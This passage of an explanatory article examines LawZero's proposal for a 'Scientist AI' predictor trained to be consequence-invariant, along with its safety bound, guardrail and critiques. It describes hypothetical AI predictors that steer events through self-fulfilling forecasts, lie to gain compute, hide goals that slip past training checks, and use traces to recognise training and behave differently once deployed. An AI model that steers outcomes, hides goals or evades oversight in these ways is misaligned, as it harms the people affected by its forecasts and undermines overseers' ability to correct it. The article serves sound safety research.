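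In the June text, the predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. A July revision changed this to "is given no stake", which is a claim about training. A trained predictor might still develop a stake that nobody gave it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that earlier researchers expected oracles to steer events because they assumed developers would use reinforcement learning to train oracles to make good predictions. A system trained that way might lie now if lying would get it more computing power, which would help it make better predictions later.

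### A fixed dataset and a Bayesian target

Under the proposal, developers freeze the dataset before a training run and label each record as either a fact or something somebody said. If a press release claims that a company is solvent, they record only that the press release made this claim. The predictor separately estimates the probability that the company is solvent. The labels are meant to stop the predictor from imitating the people who wrote the text, many of whom were trying to achieve something. The predictor should learn why companies write press releases, rather than learning to reassure lenders as a model trained to continue press releases would.

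The target of training is the *Bayesian posterior*. It starts from a prior that gives some weight to every possible causal account of the world, and more to simpler ones. It then multiplies each account's weight by the probability of the data under that account. If two accounts start with equal weight and the data are three times as likely under the first as under the second, their weights become 75% and 25%. If a company's risk of failure is 60% under the first account and 20% under the second, the posterior risk is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%.

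No computer can do this for every possible account, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. The training objective must be lowest only when the network's answers equal the posterior. Those answers depend on the prior and the frozen data, so events after release can't change them.

Developers must not reward or select the predictor for the effects of its answers. This rule applies to the objective, the updates and the choice between versions, so developers must compare versions using the fixed data. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over several answers.

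### Reshuffling equally likely futures

Bengio and colleagues express the rule mathematically by checking whether a predictor favours some equally likely futures over others. Suppose a fair coin will decide tomorrow which of two identical suppliers wins a contract. Swapping heads and tails in every possible future, along with everything that follows from them, leaves the past and all the probabilities unchanged. The swap therefore reveals favouritism in a predictor that gives one supplier a 60% chance and the other 40%.

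A shuffle, σ, is a one-to-one rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. A predictor Q is *consequence-invariant* if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every shuffle and every question, where y is the statement in question, x is the information given, and σy and σx are the same statements after the shuffle. An objective is consequence-invariant if it gives Q and its shuffled version the same value. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is just as likely to turn one shuffled predictor into another as it is to make the same change without the shuffle.

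The exact Bayesian answer passes this test. If D is the dataset and P is the prior,

P(σy | σx, D) = P(σy and σx and D) / P(σx and D) = P(y and x and D) / P(x and D) = P(y | x, D).

The middle step works because D belongs to the past, which a shuffle doesn't change, and because shuffles preserve prior probabilities.

But inaccurate predictors can pass too. Bengio and colleagues mention one that gives the same answer to everything. Another inaccurate predictor could calculate the posterior, then report 100% whenever it exceeds 60%. Its errors depend only on how likely something is, so it treats equally likely futures alike. In the company example, publishing a forecast of 100% produces an 80% risk. Because 80% is above the threshold, this predictor would still report 100%, the same exaggeration that a live accuracy score rewards. Training would penalize it for departing from the posterior,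 so the protection against exaggeration here comes from the Bayesian target, and the symmetry adds nothing to it.

The test is also only as neutral as the prior. If the prior made one supplier more likely to win, no shuffle could swap the two, and the test would allow the predictor to favour that supplier.

### A random walk that follows its forecast

In the paper's main example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the predictor's released forecast, except that the chance can't go below 25% or above 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-fulfilling. A predictor could drive the number upwards by repeatedly forecasting a 75% chance of moving up, without misstating a probability.

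The relevant shuffle is a mirror that exchanges up and down. It also turns a released forecast of 70% into one of 30%. If an invariant predictor forecasts a 75% chance of moving up when the number is at −5, it must forecast a 75% chance of moving down at +5. At zero it must forecast 50%. In general, if b(z) is the forecast of an upward move from position z, minus one half, then

b(−z) = −b(z).

A predictor that tried to hold the number near +10 would have to push it upwards at both −5 and +5, which is inconsistent with the equation. The invariance therefore rules out steering towards a target on one side of zero.

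The equation permits steering the number towards zero, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A predictor can forecast a 75% chance of moving up whenever the number is negative and a 75% chance of moving down whenever it is positive. The number then spends about a third of its time at zero, whereas under constant forecasts of 50% it would tend to wander further away. The equation also permits the opposite policy, which pushes the number away from zero. After 100 steps, the number would typically be about 50 from where it started, in a direction determined by chance.

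An accuracy score rewards both of these policies. Under the Brier score, correct forecasts of 50% average −0.25, while correct forecasts of 75% average −0.1875 in either direction. Pushing towards zero therefore averages about −0.21 and pushing away from it about −0.19. An objective that scored the predictor on these live outcomes would treat up and down alike, so it would pass the mirror test too. The plain-language rule against training on consequences excludes that objective. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective breaks the symmetry if it prefers one of two equally likely outcomes, but a preference for predictability doesn't have to favor either one. They say that exactly how the rule relates to the formal definition still needs study.

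A second version of the example gives more protection. The number starts at a random position on a ring and moves around it, like the hour hand of a clock. Every position is equivalent to every other, so an invariant predictor can't drive the number towards any particular one. The protection grows with the number of such symmetries. The paper doesn't analyse how many the real world has, but a company's failure and its survival, for example, are rarely symmetric.

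### When the forecast changes the answer

A predictor with no stake in outcomes still has to answer questions about events that its answer will affect. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating the released forecast as an *intervention*, a change made from outside. For the failing company, separate code queries the predictor for the probability of failure if the released forecast were 50%, 67% or 100%. The correct answers are 60%, 67% and 80%, respectively.

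A gloomy forecast is normally evidence of weak accounts. If the predictor treated its own released answer as evidence, it would judge the accounts to be worse whenever it considered giving a gloomy forecast. Treating the forecast as an intervention avoids this inference.

The separate code, called the *scaffold*, then looks for a forecast that matches the result it would produce, which for the company is 67%. The bank has three self-fulfilling forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, so the scaffold has to choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. One permitted criterion is a lower probability of harm, which would favour 10%. If no forecast is self-fulfilling, the scaffold picks one that is as close as possible to the result it would produce.

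A guardrail then checks the choice by comparing the predictor's estimates of how likely some designated harm is with and without the forecast's release. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% with no forecast. Releasing a forecast of 90% would multiply the odds of a run by 21, so the guardrail would withhold it. A forecast of 10% would lower the odds and could be released. The paper assumes that withholding a forecast is the cautious option, but depositors who knew how the guardrail worked might take a withheld forecast as bad news.

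The system as a whole can therefore influence events on purpose, through criteria that people wrote and can inspect. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an earlier overview from LawZero, proposed that the system could instead ignore consequences when choosing a prediction, for example by picking the one that commits least about the future. This keeps the system neutral, but for the bank it would presumably mean forecasting 60%, and depositors would face six times the risk that they would after a forecast of 10%.

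### Predictors that ignore their own effects

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.) discusses a related property called *consequence-blindness*. A model is consequence-blind if changing the expected consequences of its output doesn't change the output. Such a model can still predict how other people will respond to the consequences of their own actions. A consequence-blind predictor would estimate the company's risk of failure at 50% whether or not lenders would read the answer, much as a counterfactual oracle would. The LawZero system would publish 67%, because its scaffold takes the lenders' reaction into account.

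Blindness is easier to test, since it describes behaviour. Experimenters can change an answer's consequences and check whether the answer changes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest testing whether a model will give a false answer now to make its later predictions easier. Their definition also excludes a model that changes its answer because similar models elsewhere would make the same change, even if its own answer has no effect. But a blind predictor's forecasts, like a counterfactual oracle's, are wrong whenever publishing them affects the outcome. LawZero's scaffold is meant to avoid this problem.

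### The safety bound

Training might produce a harmful predictor by accident even if it never rewards harm. To bound the probability of this, Bengio and colleagues ask the designers to specify a harmful event, such as the system reducing people's ability to shut it down. They call a predictor *dangerous* if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering.

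They then sort predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among networks with random starting weights. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The dangerous share is at most C × R in each band, so it is also at most C × R overall. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the overall share would be at most one in a million.

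Nobody can calculate either number directly. The argument that R is tiny assumes that harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a harm that occurs only if the predictor misses 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

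Bengio and colleagues present this figure as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the 10,000 mistakes as independent. If a single false belief, such as that slow influence never harms anyone, caused all of them, the dangerous share could be as large as the share of predictors with that belief. Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalize such a belief because it would conflict with other evidence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affected the loss.

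The argument that C is small depends on training being consequence-invariant. Training that rewarded harmful effects could multiply the share of dangerous predictors by a very large factor. Consequence-invariant training gives no such reward, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if they had unusually large gradients.

The bound also requires the exact Bayesian predictor to be safe with the guardrail in place, which checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee. If each released answer could raise the odds of harm by 1% and the effects compounded, 1,000 answers could multiply the odds by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has engineered the data to cause harm, and they leave several interacting predictors to future work. Their argument addresses harms that require many mistakes or very large ones, so it offers little protection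 against a single moderately exaggerated forecast that ruins a company.

### Later datasets and later designs

The rule applies to a single training run, and the next run's dataset may include the effects of earlier forecasts.

This works well if the records show what the system released. Suppose a system publishes a 67% forecast for each of 1,000 companies, and about 667 fail. If the records include the forecasts and some companies that received none, the next predictor can learn that publishing raises the risk from 50% to 67%. If the forecasts are missing, it may estimate a 67% risk for such companies even when no forecast is published. The guardrail would then detect no harm from publishing another 67% forecast.

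A predictor might also try to shape the data that its successors will learn from. Bengio and colleagues reply that no run rewards this, because each run uses a dataset fixed in advance. This is true of each run taken separately, but a developer might try five designs over several years and keep the one whose published forecasts had the best record. That would select a design for its consequences, even though every run used a fixed dataset, much like the outer round of selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Choosing one design out of five applies some pressure, though much less than millions of updates do.

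Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantee requires training a model from scratch and that fine-tuning an existing one would lose it. LawZero plans to fine-tune existing models anyway because it is much cheaper, so its early versions would not have the guarantee. Some of those existing models may also have been trained with rewards that depended on the effects of their outputs.

Outsiders would also find it hard to confirm that a developer had met the condition. To expose a violation from a predictor's answers, a tester has to find a shuffle that moves the relevant events. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is difficult and that they may eventually want a weaker condition. An auditor could more easily read the training code and check whether results from published forecasts ever entered a score. The paper suggests testing the claim that R is small by searching for dangerous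 predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, though it could still be false if the search found none.

### Goals that training never rewarded

In response to a 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Raymond D doubted that a system that generates hypotheses about the world would lack both awareness of its situation and persistent goals. A sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself. Any mismatch between its model of the world and reality could then give rise to the equivalent of a goal, even if the system had no hidden aims and never made an inaccurate prediction.

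The bank example shows how this could happen in the newer design. Suppose the predictor wrongly estimates a 90% chance of a run whatever forecast the scaffold releases, and even if it releases none. The scaffold finds only one consistent forecast, 90%. The guardrail allows it because the estimated risk is no higher than with no forecast. Depositors read the forecast, and the chance of a run becomes 90%. The published forecast was accurate, so the outcome does not reveal that a forecast of 10% would probably have saved the bank. A predictor that made this mistake about many banks would behave much as if it were trying to make them fail. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such "what if" questions remains an open problem.

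*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another response to the 2025 paper, argues that a system can't learn what causes what unless it takes actions or starts from causal assumptions. This matters for forecasts because weak companies attract gloomy forecasts and also fail more often, so past records alone may not show how much damage the forecasts did. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects. Bengio answered in the interview that the predictor can learn from records of what any person or machine did and what followed, so it doesn't need to act itself, though some person or machine must already have tried the relevant actions.

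The same post objects that a safe predictor might still give dangerous answers. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover cases where people use the predictor as part of an agent.

A harder case is a network that has developed a goal and hides it. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect that hiding it would be difficult. First, the system has to support its answers with explanations in ordinary language, which might reveal the goal. Second, if the network secretly steered its safety-critical answers, they would depart from the Bayesian posterior and raise its loss.

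The second reason depends on which questions the training includes. The two imaginary programs described at the start differ only on published forecasts of future events, which have no recorded outcomes yet. The paper therefore requires training to include questions about the effects of releasing answers. But nobody can calculate the exact posterior for those questions, so training has to detect errors by checking whether the answers fit the data and one another. A well-hidden goal might pass those checks, although nothing in the training would reward it for doing so.

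### Experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have tested consequence-invariant training. LawZero's *Research* page listed none in late November 2026, but the page was incomplete, since it also left out the June paper. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, reports that critics doubt the approach would be that solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late.

One experiment on LawZero's page is relevant to testing such a predictor. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, either by switching parts of it off or by adding random noise. The models could easily identify which sentence the disturbance had affected, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network in this way during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such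 traces to recognise that it is being trained. A predictor that could do this might answer differently once in use, and tests that resembled training would then miss any steering.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two comparisons that LawZero planned to run. In the first, it would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune a larger model and measure whether deception declines as fine-tuning continues. Most of the openly available models that LawZero had already tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had overfitted them to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new training has made a model less capable. Both comparisons would measure honesty and general ability,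 but a model could do well on both measures without ever being asked a question whose answer its own forecast could change.
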